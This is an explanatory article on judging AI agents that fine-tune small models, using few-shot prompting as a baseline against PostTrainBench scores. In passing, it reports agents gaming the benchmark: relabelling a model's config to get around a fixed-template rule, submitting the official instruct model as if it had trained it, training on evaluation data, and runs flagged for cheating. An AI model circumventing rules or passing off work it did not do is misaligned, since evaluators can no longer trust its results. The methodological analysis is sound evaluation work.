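# Few-shot prompting as a baseline for judging agent-driven fine-tuning

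## What agent-driven fine-tuning is and why the starting model needs a fair prompt

In agent-driven fine-tuning, an AI agent trains another language model. The agent is itself a language model that can search the web and write and run code. A person specifies the model to improve and the test to improve it on. The agent chooses the data and the method, writes and runs the training code, and returns the trained model. Reports of such work usually give the result as a gain, which is the model's score after training minus its score before.

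That gain can be large simply because the starting score was low. Many untrained models score badly because nothing in the prompt shows them what an answer should look like, and a few worked examples can fix much of this without any training. Judging what the agent's training contributed therefore requires knowing the untrained model's score with a decent prompt.

### Base models and post-training

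A language model begins as a base model, which its developer has trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage, it only continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, and the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly wrote "George W. Bush", then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

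Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers a question and stops. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by training the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, using the same next-token objective as before, which makes similar responses more likely. Full SFT changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices alongside them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices B and A, for example of rank 16, and the model computes with W + BA. That means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. When NVIDIA adapted Cosmos 3 Nano, a model that answers questions about video, it reported that LoRA took roughly one-seventh as many GPU hours as full SFT.

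In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires no example answers to copy. Agents mostly use a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes several answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the group's average. A right answer among wrong ones scores above the average, so it becomes more probable. If every answer is wrong, the scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from, so RL of this kind only works on a model that already succeeds occasionally.

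### A ten-hour run

The best-documented runs come from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark that gives an agent a small base model, a target test, one H100 GPU and ten hours. The agent may use any method and almost any data, but it may not train on the test questions, swap in another model, or change the scoring script or its prompt templates. So if the starting model fails because of the template, the agent can only fix the problem by training the model.

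In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to improve its score on HumanEval, a set of Python functions to complete. The agent first tested the starting model on 20 problems, and it solved none. The agent then searched the web for a coding dataset and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA, which filtered out training examples containing any of about 70 HumanEval function names. The first training job, on 203,178 examples, timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The scoring script crashed because a configuration file was missing. After the agent fetched the file, the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A final round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in API charges.

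Other runs follow much the same loop. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an average of 3.8 training jobs and 13.8 evaluations per run across 1,338 logged runs on the benchmark, although only 900 of the runs launched any training. In one log, four rounds of SFT raised a model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, from 10% to 65% within four hours. From one training job to the next, agents switched algorithm, data source or training stages only 2.1% of the time. Otherwise, they made smaller changes, such as cleaning the data, adjusting the learning rate or using a different chat format. Agents in some newer systems use more varied methods. Those in *Athanor* (2026) fine-tuned for the first hours, then switched to GRPO, and several later used self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs.

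### How a right answer scores zero

Take one question. A box holds 12 eggs; a cook buys 3 boxes and uses 7 eggs; how many eggs are left? Suppose the base model can do this sum, in the sense that it will usually produce 29 if the text leads up to the answer in a familiar way. It can still score zero. (The outputs below are invented, but the failures are common ones.)

The model may keep writing after it answers the question. It writes "29" and then, because exercises in its training text tend to come in batches, adds a new question about 5 boxes and 11 eggs and its answer, 49. A scorer that takes the last number in the output reads 49 and marks the original question wrong.

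The chat template can also keep the model from answering. A chat template is the set of fixed markers placed around the user's and assistant's turns, and a model normally learns what they mean during post-training. PyTorch's documentation warns that the extra markers of Llama 3 Base are untrained and recommends a different prompt format for it. If the egg question is wrapped in markers like these, the model may repeat the question or continue writing as the user, and never produce the number 29, though it might have done so from plain text.

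A model can also give a correct answer in a format the scorer does not recognize. For example, "So the cook still has 29 eggs" is correct, but a scorer that reads only the text after "The answer is" will miss it. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert points out that one popular mathematics dataset puts its answers after those words and another puts them in a typeset box, and that a format mismatch can cut a model's score from 60% to near zero. While checking their training data, the *Athanor* agents also found answer formats that the scorer could not parse.

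All three failures lower the zero-shot score, the model's score when it gets the question without worked examples. Rank and colleagues say that base models often fail zero-shot because their answers have the wrong format, and that a competent agent can fix this fairly quickly with simple SFT. A prompt can often correct the format faster than SFT can.

### Few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before the question. The weights stay as they are. For the eggs, a two-shot prompt could read:

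```
Question: A shelf holds 8 books. Mia fills 4 shelves and
lends out 5 books. How many books does she have left?
Answer: 4 shelves hold 4 x 8 = 32 books. 32 - 5 = 27.
The answer is 27.
```

Question: A bus has 40 seats. 26 people get on, then 9 more.
How many seats are free?
Answer: 26 + 9 = 35 people are on the bus. 40 - 35 = 5.
The answer is 5.

Question: A box holds 12 eggs. A cook buys 3 boxes and uses
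7 eggs. How many eggs are left?
Answer:
```

A base model continues patterns, and the pattern here is clearly some working, followed by "The answer is" and a number. After the number, the model will probably generate a fourth question, so the scoring script should stop reading at the next "Question:".

In-context learning means picking up a task from the text in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, established the terms zero-shot, one-shot, and few-shot. Zero-shot meant giving the model only an instruction, one-shot meant giving it one demonstration, and few-shot meant giving it as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Evaluators of base models later settled on fewer. Lambert says the customary numbers are five for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and eight for GSM8K.

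How much the examples help varies a great deal. They raised GPT-3's score on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, only from 81.5 to 85.0. For the base version of Gemma-2-9B, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that three worked examples added between 20 and 54 points of accuracy. More examples are not always better. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 on a four-way classification task with no examples (on a scale where 1 is perfect), rose sharply with one, and fell back to 0.553 with eight. For strong recent models, the effect can vanish. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples mainly align the output format, and that zero-shot prompts did as well or better in most of its settings. An unfair prompt is therefore mostly a problem for base models, which agents often start from.

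### Splitting the gain

Call the untrained model's zero-shot score Z, its few-shot score F, and the trained model's score A, all on the same questions with the same scorer. Then

A − Z = (F − Z) + (A − F).

F is the simplest prompted baseline, which is the score of the untrained starting model under a stated prompting method. Reports usually give the total gain, A − Z. Of that total, F − Z is available without training, and A − F is the gain over prompting.

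In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 10% zero-shot and 45% few-shot, and an agent trains it to 60%. The gain over the zero-shot score is 50 points, but few-shot prompting alone provides 35 of those, so the gain over prompting is 15. If a weaker agent trains the same model to 40%, it can truthfully report that it raised the score by 30 points, to four times the original, even though the trained model scores 5 points lower than the base model with a few-shot prompt.

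The identity holds for any three numbers. Two models can both score 45% and differ on many individual questions, so the trained model's first 35 points may not come from the same questions that the prompted model gets right.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) gives a real example of all three scores, though a person rather than an agent designed the training. OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, scored 0.08% on GSM8K zero-shot, 18.3% with three examples in the prompt, and 44.4% after RL that kept those examples in the prompt. The prompt therefore accounts for 18.2 of the 44.3 points gained, and training for 26.1. About 63% of the zero-shot outputs had the answer tags that the scorer required, but the text between the tags was often the question again or scraps of web markup, so the model was doing more wrong than misplacing its answers.

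The examples also made the training possible. Hou calculates that at a success rate of 0.08%, all eight sampled answers in a group are wrong with probability 0.994. When that happens, GRPO has nothing to compare. Without the prompt, training would probably not have produced some of the 26 points credited to it.

### Who needs the number, and what it can settle

People who track the automation of AI research read these scores as a measure of how well agents do a researcher's job. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, shows the benchmark's public leaderboard on its *PostTrainBench* page. If most of a gain comes from fixing the format of the model's answers, it is evidence that agents can run and debug a standard training script. That is useful to know, but it is a smaller achievement than finding out how to make a model reason better.

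People who assess risk care about this too, because agents that could do all of post-training might speed up AI development beyond what human overseers can follow. F is also useful to them by itself. If an open base model scores 10% zero-shot on a worrying task but 45% with a handful of examples, anyone who downloads it can reach 45% without fine-tuning, even though the zero-shot score makes the model look harmless.

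A fair prompt for the starting model also matters to buyers. Fastino Labs (2026), which sells a fine-tuning agent, announced that it had raised a model's score from 15.86% to 59.23% on FinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, in under ten hours. NVIDIA advertises an agent-run workflow that took its video model from a zero-shot score of 54.41% to 87.14%. Both gains may be real, but a customer deciding whether to pay for training could instead write a better prompt, which is cheaper. The trained model therefore has to beat the starting model's score with that better prompt.

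A − F can be positive even if training gave the model no new capability. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, and both training and prompting can do this. Three examples may elicit the same ability less effectively than training does, and a better prompt might close the gap. Test answers that leak into the training data would also raise A. Lambert describes much of post-training as elicitation, though he expects that view to hold for light recipes and not for the heavy RL behind frontier models. Ten hours on one GPU is a light recipe, so it seems reasonable to suspect elicitation first in such runs and to ask for separate tests before claiming new capability.

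Training can still be useful when A − F is small. The trained model doesn't need examples in front of every request, which saves tokens, and it can work inside a chat product whose template the base model could not handle. It may also follow a required layout more consistently. The three examples that added 20 to 54 points for Gemma-2-9B did much less for its layout. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the prompted base model produced the numbered steps the researchers needed at most 22% of the time, while the instruction-tuned version produced them reliably. Someone whose software has to read those steps would want the training even if accuracy were equal.

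## How few-shot prompting changes the reading of PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues published zero-shot, few-shot and trained scores for the same models on the same tests, so anyone can work out how much of the agents' gains on PostTrainBench few-shot prompting can match without any training. In March 2026, it matched about two-thirds of the best agent's gain. Agents have improved a good deal since then and that share has fallen, but it is still about half on the strongest of the four base models.

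### Tests, templates and weights

The benchmark pairs four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with seven tests. Besides GSM8K and HumanEval, the tests include AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. BFCL tests function calling. The model is given a request and a function's specification, and must write a syntactically correct call with exactly the right arguments. GPT-5-mini grades the remaining two tests. HealthBench-Easy consists of 245 medical conversations, and ArenaHard-Writing compares a model's creative writing with that of Qwen3-1.7B.

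Four models and seven tests make 28 combinations, each with its own ten-hour run. Renting the GPUs for a full pass costs up to about $840, on top of the agent's API charges. The leading agents made three passes.

The scoring script puts every question inside a chat template and gives no worked examples, except on GSM8K, where the prompt contains ten. Rank and colleagues fixed the templates to separate what agents achieve by training from what they might achieve by rewriting the prompt. This is sensible for comparing agents, but it makes the starting scores very low. On GPQA, the four untrained models average 8.5%, when guessing would get 25%. So the researchers also ran the base models with few-shot prompts and no chat template for comparison.

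One agent, Gemini 3 Pro, found a way around the rule. It had trained SmolLM3 with a different template from the one the script uses for that model. After finding the mismatch, it relabelled the finished model as a Qwen2 model in the configuration file so that the script would apply the template used in training. It mentioned the workaround in its final message.

The headline score is a weighted average. Rank and colleagues first average each test over the four base models, then give test *i* the weight

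w_i = 1 / (instruct score on test i − zero-shot score on test i),

and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The instruct score is that of the official instruct models. A test on which those models improved little over the base models gets a large weight, so one point on GPQA counts three times as much as one point on BFCL. Multiplying a test's weight by its gap cancels the gap, which means that going all the way from the zero-shot score to the official score adds the same amount on every test, about 6.2 points. An agent earns those 6.2 points for a climb of 28 points on AIME or of 84 on BFCL.

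### The March 2026 scores

The untrained models averaged 7.5 zero-shot and 18.1 with few-shot prompts. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 23.2 ± 1.8 (the standard deviation over its three passes), and the official instruct models averaged 51.1. In the notation used earlier,

A − Z = 23.2 − 7.5 = 15.7 points,
F − Z = 18.1 − 7.5 = 10.6 points,
A − F = 23.2 − 18.1 = 5.1 points.

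Measured from the zero-shot score, the agent tripled the models' performance. Measured from the few-shot score, it raised performance by 28%.

The few-shot score also changes how the agents' progress looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1 in Claude Code. The Opus score is more than double the zero-shot score but still below the 18.1 that the untrained models reached with a few examples in the prompt. Of the 22 combinations of agent and software that the researchers ranked, five scored above 18.1, one tied with it, and sixteen scored below it. Rank and colleagues concluded that no agent yet consistently outperformed few-shot prompting.

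### Function calling supplies the whole lead

The table splits both steps by test. The last two columns are in points of the weighted average. The paper does not report these values, which are calculated from its rounded scores and weights.

| Test | Weight | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Opus 4.6 | Official instruct | Few-shot minus zero-shot, weighted | Opus 4.6 minus few-shot, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
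| AIME 2025 | 0.227 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 0.090 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| BFCL | 0.075 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 | +5.5 |
| GPQA | 0.225 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | +3.2 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.094 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | +2.3 | −0.4 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 0.184 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| HumanEval | 0.106 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
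| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | +10.6 | +5.1 |

Opus 4.6 leads few-shot prompting by 5.1 points, but BFCL contributes 5.5 points to that lead, so Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on the other six tests combined. If BFCL is left out and the remaining weights are rescaled, few-shot prompting and GPT-5.4 both score 19.4, and Opus 4.6 scores 18.9. No agent in the March results beats few-shot prompting on those six tests combined.

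The HumanEval result reflects worst on the agent. After the agent trained them for up to ten hours each, the models solved 24.7% of the problems on average. Without this training, the same models solved 31.5% when the prompt included examples before the question.

The GPQA results are another reason to read the few-shot score with caution. GPQA provides 3.2 of the 10.6 points that few-shot prompting adds, more than any other test, but the prompted models still score only 22.6%, which is below chance. Always answering "A" would score about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. The examples mostly got the models to print a letter that the scorer could read. Opus 4.6's 25.5% is also no better than guessing, so the agent's 0.7-point advantage from GPQA doesn't show that its models know more science.

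The BFCL result still has value, since few-shot prompting did not produce a model that calls functions reliably. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this test, against 67% for Google's own instruct version, though several agents trained on BFCL's evaluation data. But the lead of 23.2 over 18.1 comes from one skill out of seven, so it doesn't show a general advantage of training over prompting.

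### Was the few-shot score itself too low?

The average few-shot score of 1.7 on BFCL comes entirely from Gemma-3-4B, which scored 6.7. The other three models scored 0.0. Qwen3-4B solved 74.4% of GSM8K with a few-shot prompt, so its zero on BFCL looks much more like a formatting failure, which few-shot prompting is meant to prevent, than an inability to write a correct function call. The scorer may expect the call inside special markup that the chat template introduces, and the few-shot run had no chat template. Rank and colleagues don't say what went wrong, and only the raw outputs could show it.

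Later results on the benchmark also support this. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent system for post-training, lists the public scores of other agents for each base model. On BFCL, those scores tend to be all or nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 got 91 with Qwen3-1.7B and 0 with the larger Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5 got exactly 46 with three of the four models, which would be the average of one run at 92 and one at 0. Some of the zeros may be penalties, because a run that the benchmark's judge flags for cheating receives the untrained model's score. Still, if the models learned the skill gradually, there would be more scores in the middle. The pattern suggests that a model either produces the expected format or doesn't, and that once it does, most of its answers are right.

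Each point on BFCL adds 0.075 points to the average. Even with a working BFCL prompt, few-shot prompting would have needed a BFCL score of about 70 to match Opus 4.6 in March. That is a high bar, slightly above the official Gemma model's score. A score of 35 would have halved Opus 4.6's lead.

Gemma-3-4B's results on two other tests raise a similar suspicion. With few-shot prompts it scored 6.0 on GSM8K and 0.5 on HumanEval, almost the same as its zero-shot scores of 6.1 and 0.6. SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, scored 52.9 and 32.4 with few-shot prompts. The examples clearly helped Gemma on GPQA, where its score rose from 1.6 to 21.4, so a prompt that suited it badly could explain its low scores on the other two tests. Its pretraining may also have included much less mathematics and code than SmolLM3's. If Gemma had matched SmolLM3 on both tests, the overall few-shot average would have been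 about 1.9 points higher.

The few-shot run both added examples and removed the chat template, and either change could raise a score. On GSM8K, the score that Rank and colleagues label zero-shot is 20.4, but that prompt already had ten worked examples if they followed their stated protocol. The few-shot score, without the template, is 45.0. Since both prompts had examples, most of the 24.6-point gain probably came from removing the template, although the examples may also have differed. (The paper gives the few-shot run's temperature, 0.6, and top-p, 0.95, but not the number of examples.) Separating the two effects on the other six tests would require two more runs, one with both examples and the template and one with neither.

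The distinction matters little when measuring what training added, because dropping a template is no harder than adding examples, and a user of the base model can do both. It matters more when judging the agent's skill. The agent had to make its model work inside a template that the few-shot run could discard, so the 5.1-point lead understates what the agent accomplished under the rules it was given.

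The zero-shot scores also affect the average through the weights, which PostTrainBench calculates from them. If it had used the few-shot scores instead, GPQA would have counted for about 32% of the average and BFCL for about 5%, and Opus 4.6's lead would have shrunk by almost a third, from 5.1 points to 3.6. The few-shot weights aren't necessarily better, but they are a reasonable alternative, so the lead depends too much on the choice of weights to be quoted to a decimal place.

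### Scores since March

The agents soon took a clear lead over few-shot prompting. In the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Rank and colleagues reported 27.9 for the best agent, with the official instruct models unchanged at 51.1. If the few-shot average was still 18.1, even a perfect BFCL score would raise it by only 7.3 points, to 25.4, so at least 2.5 points of the best agent's lead had to come from the other tests.

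The benchmark itself then changed. Its maintainers released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder, and issued rules for a version 1.2 in September. The public scores listed in *TrainExplorer* appear to be from version 1.1. The averages for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3 agree to the second decimal with the ones that Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, label as official results for that version. (For Opus 4.8 the two lists disagree, with 32.9 in one and 33.8 in the other.)

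In the *TrainExplorer* list, the best general-purpose agent is GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, with a score of 36.2. Neither list includes a few-shot score for version 1.1, but both include the zero-shot and official instruct averages, 7.53 and 51.14, which match the March figures. So it is reasonable, with some caution, to keep using the March few-shot score of 18.1 for this version.

On that basis, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 28.7 points over the zero-shot score, and few-shot prompting accounts for 10.6 (37%) of them. The agent's remaining lead of 18.1 points over few-shot prompting is more than three times the lead Opus 4.6 had in March, and it is spread differently across the tests. BFCL contributes 6.9 points, HumanEval 3.4 and GSM8K 2.3, and the agent beats few-shot prompting on every test. Without BFCL, the agent scores 31.5 and few-shot prompting scores 19.4.

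Leaving out BFCL also changes which agent comes first. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranks third among the general-purpose agents, with an overall score of 32.0, because it scored 9.7 on BFCL. On the other six tests it averages 33.8, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 31.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.5. A reader looking for the agent that adds most to what prompting already provides would therefore pick a different one from the leaderboard than from the six tests.

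Some of the newer gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. Agents seldom used this method before. Gao and colleagues studied the training runs of several agents and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used distillation in 10 of its 28 runs, six of them on HealthBench or ArenaHard. Claude Fable 5 used it only on those two tests, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used it. The rules allow an agent to distil from a model it runs locally. When distillation raises a writing score, the small model has learned something about how a better writer answers, which is more than a formatting fix. It is still a fairly simple strategy, as Gao and colleagues point out. Gains from it are also little evidence of whether the agent could improve a model that had no better teacher.

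The system described in *TrainExplorer* scored higher, at 39.0. One of its agents draws up candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. The others then change one component of the training at a time and compare results to see which change helped. The ordinary Claude Code agent scored 31.7 with the same underlying model, GLM-5.2. The paper presents an improvement from 7.53 to 39.02, a gain of 31.5 points. Measured against few-shot prompting, the gain is 20.9 points, which is still large. However, the system chooses its final model by its scores on the test, and nothing indicates that anyone chose the few-shot prompts that way.

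The scores 23.2, 27.9 and 36.2 can't be read as a growth curve because they don't all come from the same version of the benchmark. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 20.2 at its high-effort setting, and the later list shows 19.0 for GPT-5.4. Its scores on AIME, GPQA, GSM8K and HumanEval are the same in both after rounding, but its BFCL score fell from 31.1 to 23.6 and its HealthBench score from 17.3 to 13.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose slightly, from 21.6 to 22.0, again with most of its test scores unchanged. Most likely, the maintainers judged or scored the same runs again under the new rules. A score from version 1.2 should also be compared with a few-shot score measured under version 1.2.

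### The strongest base model

The four base models respond differently to a prompt, which an average over all four hides, so the next table gives the weighted average for each one. The few-shot column and the two columns of leads are calculated from the published test scores. The agent is GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Base model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official instruct | Lead over few-shot | Lead without BFCL |
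|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.3 | 28.7 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.7 | 18.5 | 34.9 | 49.4 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.5 | 14.9 | 36.5 | 44.8 | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.6 | 10.3 | 32.4 | 46.6 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| All four | 7.5 | 18.1 | 36.2 | 51.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 |

The agent adds less when the base model already does well with a prompt. With Qwen3-4B, few-shot prompting accounts for 53% of the agent's gain over the zero-shot score. With Gemma, it accounts for 21%, though some of that difference may be due to Gemma's doubtful few-shot scores. Qwen3-4B is the fairest single case for comparing training with prompting, because its few-shot prompt plainly worked on most tests, with 74.4% on GSM8K and 67.7% on HumanEval.

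Without BFCL, the agent averages 36.9 on Qwen3-4B, against 31.0 for few-shot prompting. The agent still leads on all six remaining tests, by 14.9 points on HumanEval and 13.7 on ArenaHard, but by only about 4 to 6 on GPQA, GSM8K and HealthBench and by 1 on AIME. GPT-5.6 Sol is also no longer the strongest agent. Opus 4.8 averages 41.9 on the six tests and Kimi K3 averages 41.7, both more than ten points above few-shot prompting.

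The "Avg" column in the paper's appendix, where Rank and colleagues list the few-shot scores by base model, is unsuitable for this calculation. For Qwen3-4B it gives 31.7, the plain average of the seven tests, but the leaderboard uses the weighted average, which is 28.7. Comparing 31.7 with the agent's 41.2 would understate the agent's lead by three points. The column's values for SmolLM3 and Gemma, 10.8 and 8.9, match neither kind of average. The individual test scores do seem sound, because weighting them for each model and averaging the four results gives the 18.1 in the main table.

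### How far formatting alone could go

Rank and colleagues expected the climb from 7.5 to the 30% range to be relatively easy, since better formatting and instruction-following would be enough, so they did not treat these early gains as evidence of sophisticated research. They thought approaching the official models, at around 50, would be harder and would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

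The few-shot scores allow a rough check of that figure. Few-shot prompting averages 18.1. If correct formatting were also enough for a perfect score on BFCL, the average would be 25.4. If Gemma's prompt had also worked as well as SmolLM3's on GSM8K and HumanEval, it would be about 27. These assumptions are generous, but the result is close to 30, so the estimate looks about right for the four models together.

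This also fits what agents do early in a run. Gao and colleagues found that in the successful runs of an agent they had trained, the first improvements typically came from correcting the format of the training data and the outputs. One common fault was that the trained model never learned to produce the token that ends an answer, so it kept writing. They counted 23 cases of this in a sample of 100 runs they collected from leading models. Agents can also introduce formatting problems, which may partly explain why so many trained models did worse than a prompt in March.

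For Qwen3-4B, a threshold of 30 is too low. The same sum of the few-shot score and a perfect BFCL score gives about 36 for this model, only five points below GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.2. *TrainExplorer* reached 49.5 with Qwen3-4B, including 26.7% on AIME, where the few-shot prompt got 9.0% and the official instruct model gets 53.3%. A misplaced answer marker is unlikely to explain such a large gain over the few-shot prompt on competition mathematics, although some other kind of elicitation could.

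## Choose the comparison that fits the claim

*TrainExplorer* scored 39.0 on PostTrainBench, which is well above the zero-shot average, above few-shot prompting by a smaller margin, and 12.1 points below the official instruct models. All three comparisons are correct, but they support different claims. Reports of agent-driven fine-tuning usually make one of four claims, and a comparison that settles one can be nearly useless for another.

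| Claim | Compare the trained model with | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can run a training pipeline | The starting model's zero-shot score, from the same scoring script | Whether a prompt would have done as well |
| Training added something prompting could not | The best prompted baseline for the starting model | Whether the gain is new capability or better elicitation |
| The agent matches human engineers | The official instruct model, or people with the same budget | With an official model, how people would do if they aimed at one test |
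| The agent's choices mattered | A fixed standard recipe with the same compute | Whether a better fixed recipe exists |

The "best" prompted baseline is only the best anyone has found, so a better prompt can later overturn a claim based on it. A fixed standard recipe is a training script written before the run and not adjusted to the results, such as one round of SFT on a public dataset with the training library's default settings.

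### What a zero-shot start can show

Some agents fail to beat even the zero-shot score. In the March results on PostTrainBench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.2 and Qwen3 Max 7.4, while the untrained models scored 7.5. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs stopped after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a usable model. An agent that beats the zero-shot score has at least found data, finished a training job and saved weights that load. An agent that can do this doesn't need long to beat it. Rank and colleagues found that agents reached scores of about 10 to 12 after one hour.

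Beating the zero-shot score doesn't prove that an agent trained the model. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruct version, which easily beats that score. Someone therefore has to check that the agent produced the submitted weights by training the starting model.

### Is few-shot prompting the wrong bar?

One could object that the agents were never competing with few-shot prompting. Rank and colleagues told each agent to train a small model to excel at a given test and scored only the weights it handed in, so an agent that found excellent worked examples could not have submitted them. On this view, an agent did its job if its model answers properly without examples, even if the untrained model scores higher with them.

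This is right as a defence of the agent's engineering. In the controlled runs of Lim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 raised one base model's average on three tests from 5.4 to 19.0. It had to write training code, find suitable data and produce a working model, and the existence of a good prompt doesn't diminish that work.

But the objection doesn't support the claim that the model became more capable. With the templates fixed, training must have caused the rise in the score, though prompting alone might have produced the same rise. To find out whether training added anything that prompting could not, evaluators have to test the original model with a few-shot prompt.

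A zero-shot comparison is enough to support the claim that "the agent fine-tuned the model successfully". The claim that "the agent taught the model to reason" is about added capability, so it needs a few-shot baseline, whatever the agent's instructions were.

### How the starting score drives "gap closed"

Some reports give the agent's result as a share of the distance to the official instruct model:

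gap closed = (A − B) / (I − B),

where A is the trained model's score, B the starting score and I the official instruct model's score. It is 0% if training changed nothing and 100% if the trained model matches the official one. The measure looks as if it compares the agent with human engineers, but it depends heavily on B, as a rearrangement makes clear:

1 − gap closed = (I − A) / (I − B).

The left side is the share of the gap that remains. The points still missing, I − A, don't depend on the starting score. A lower B makes the whole gap larger, so the same shortfall is a smaller share of it. Suppose the official model scores 70 and the trained model scores 50. With that same trained model, the agent has closed 67% of the gap from a starting score of 10, 33% from 40, and −100% from 60.

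(When the trained model beats the official one, the effect reverses. On BFCL, *TrainExplorer* scored 92 and the official models 85. That is 108% of the gap from the zero-shot score of 1.5, and it would be 120% from a start of 50.)

Lim and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. They had agents train Qwen3-1.7B-Base for GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME 2025, with three runs per setting and ten hours per run. The base model averaged 5.44 zero-shot, and the official instruct model averaged 62.83. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, raised the base model's average to 33.34, which they report as closing 48.6% of the gap between the two.

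They also built an improved agent from the same model. It kept a journal of its experiments, could search a library of training recipes and known pitfalls, and could ask a second agent to diagnose a checkpoint. It averaged 48.55, which closed 75.1% of the gap.

Rank and colleagues published few-shot scores for the same base model: 46.7 on GSM8K, 25.2 on HumanEval and 5.3 on AIME, an average of 25.7. Putting that in place of the zero-shot score changes the result for Opus 4.6 as follows:

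from zero-shot: (33.34 − 5.44) / (62.83 − 5.44) = 27.90 / 57.39 = 48.6%,
from few-shot: (33.34 − 25.73) / (62.83 − 25.73) = 7.61 / 37.10 ≈ 21%.

The last column of the next table shows the same calculation for the other agents. It combines figures from two papers, and neither paper reports the calculated values.

| Agent | Average score | Gap closed from zero-shot | Gap closed from few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
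| Opus 4.6, improved agent | 48.55 | 75.1% | about 62% |
| Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 33.34 | 48.6% | about 21% |
| GLM-5.2 (Claude Code) | 32.45 | 47.1% | about 18% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex) | 18.95 | 23.5% | about −18% |

GPT-5.2 appears to have closed almost a quarter of the gap, but the models it trained score below the few-shot baseline on all three tests. Models trained by Opus 4.6 beat it by 18.0 points on GSM8K and fall about 2 points short on AIME. They also beat it by 6.8 points on HumanEval, but the standard deviation across the three runs on that test was 10.4.

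The improved agent beats few-shot prompting by about 31 points on GSM8K and 38 on HumanEval, but only matches it on AIME. Measuring from zero-shot understates its lead over the ordinary agent: it closed about one and a half times as much of the gap from zero-shot, but three times as much from few-shot. *TrainExplorer* averaged 51.0 with the same base model on the same three tests, which closes about 79% of the gap from zero-shot and 68% from few-shot, using the endpoints above. The choice of B matters less as a trained model gets closer to the official score.

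The few-shot column is approximate because the two papers used different setups. Lim and colleagues gave each run four A800 GPUs, while Rank and colleagues allowed one H100, which affects the agents' scores but not the prompted baseline. The prompts also differ, since the few-shot run had no chat template. This probably explains much of the gap between the base model's GSM8K scores of 10.8 in one paper and 46.7 in the other. Rank and colleagues' few-shot run may also have used different sampling settings from those behind Lim and colleagues' scores.

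An error in B also changes the share of the gap closed by more when B is higher. One extra point on B lowers Opus 4.6's share by about 0.9 percentage points at the zero-shot start and about 2.1 at the few-shot start. If the few-shot average under Lim and colleagues' conditions were 20, Opus 4.6 would have closed 31% of the gap, and if it were 30, only 10%. Both figures are far below 48.6%, so the drop is real even though its exact size is uncertain. Anyone who reports the share of the gap closed should also report A, B and I, and how they prompted the model to get B.

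### Reports that start from the untrained model

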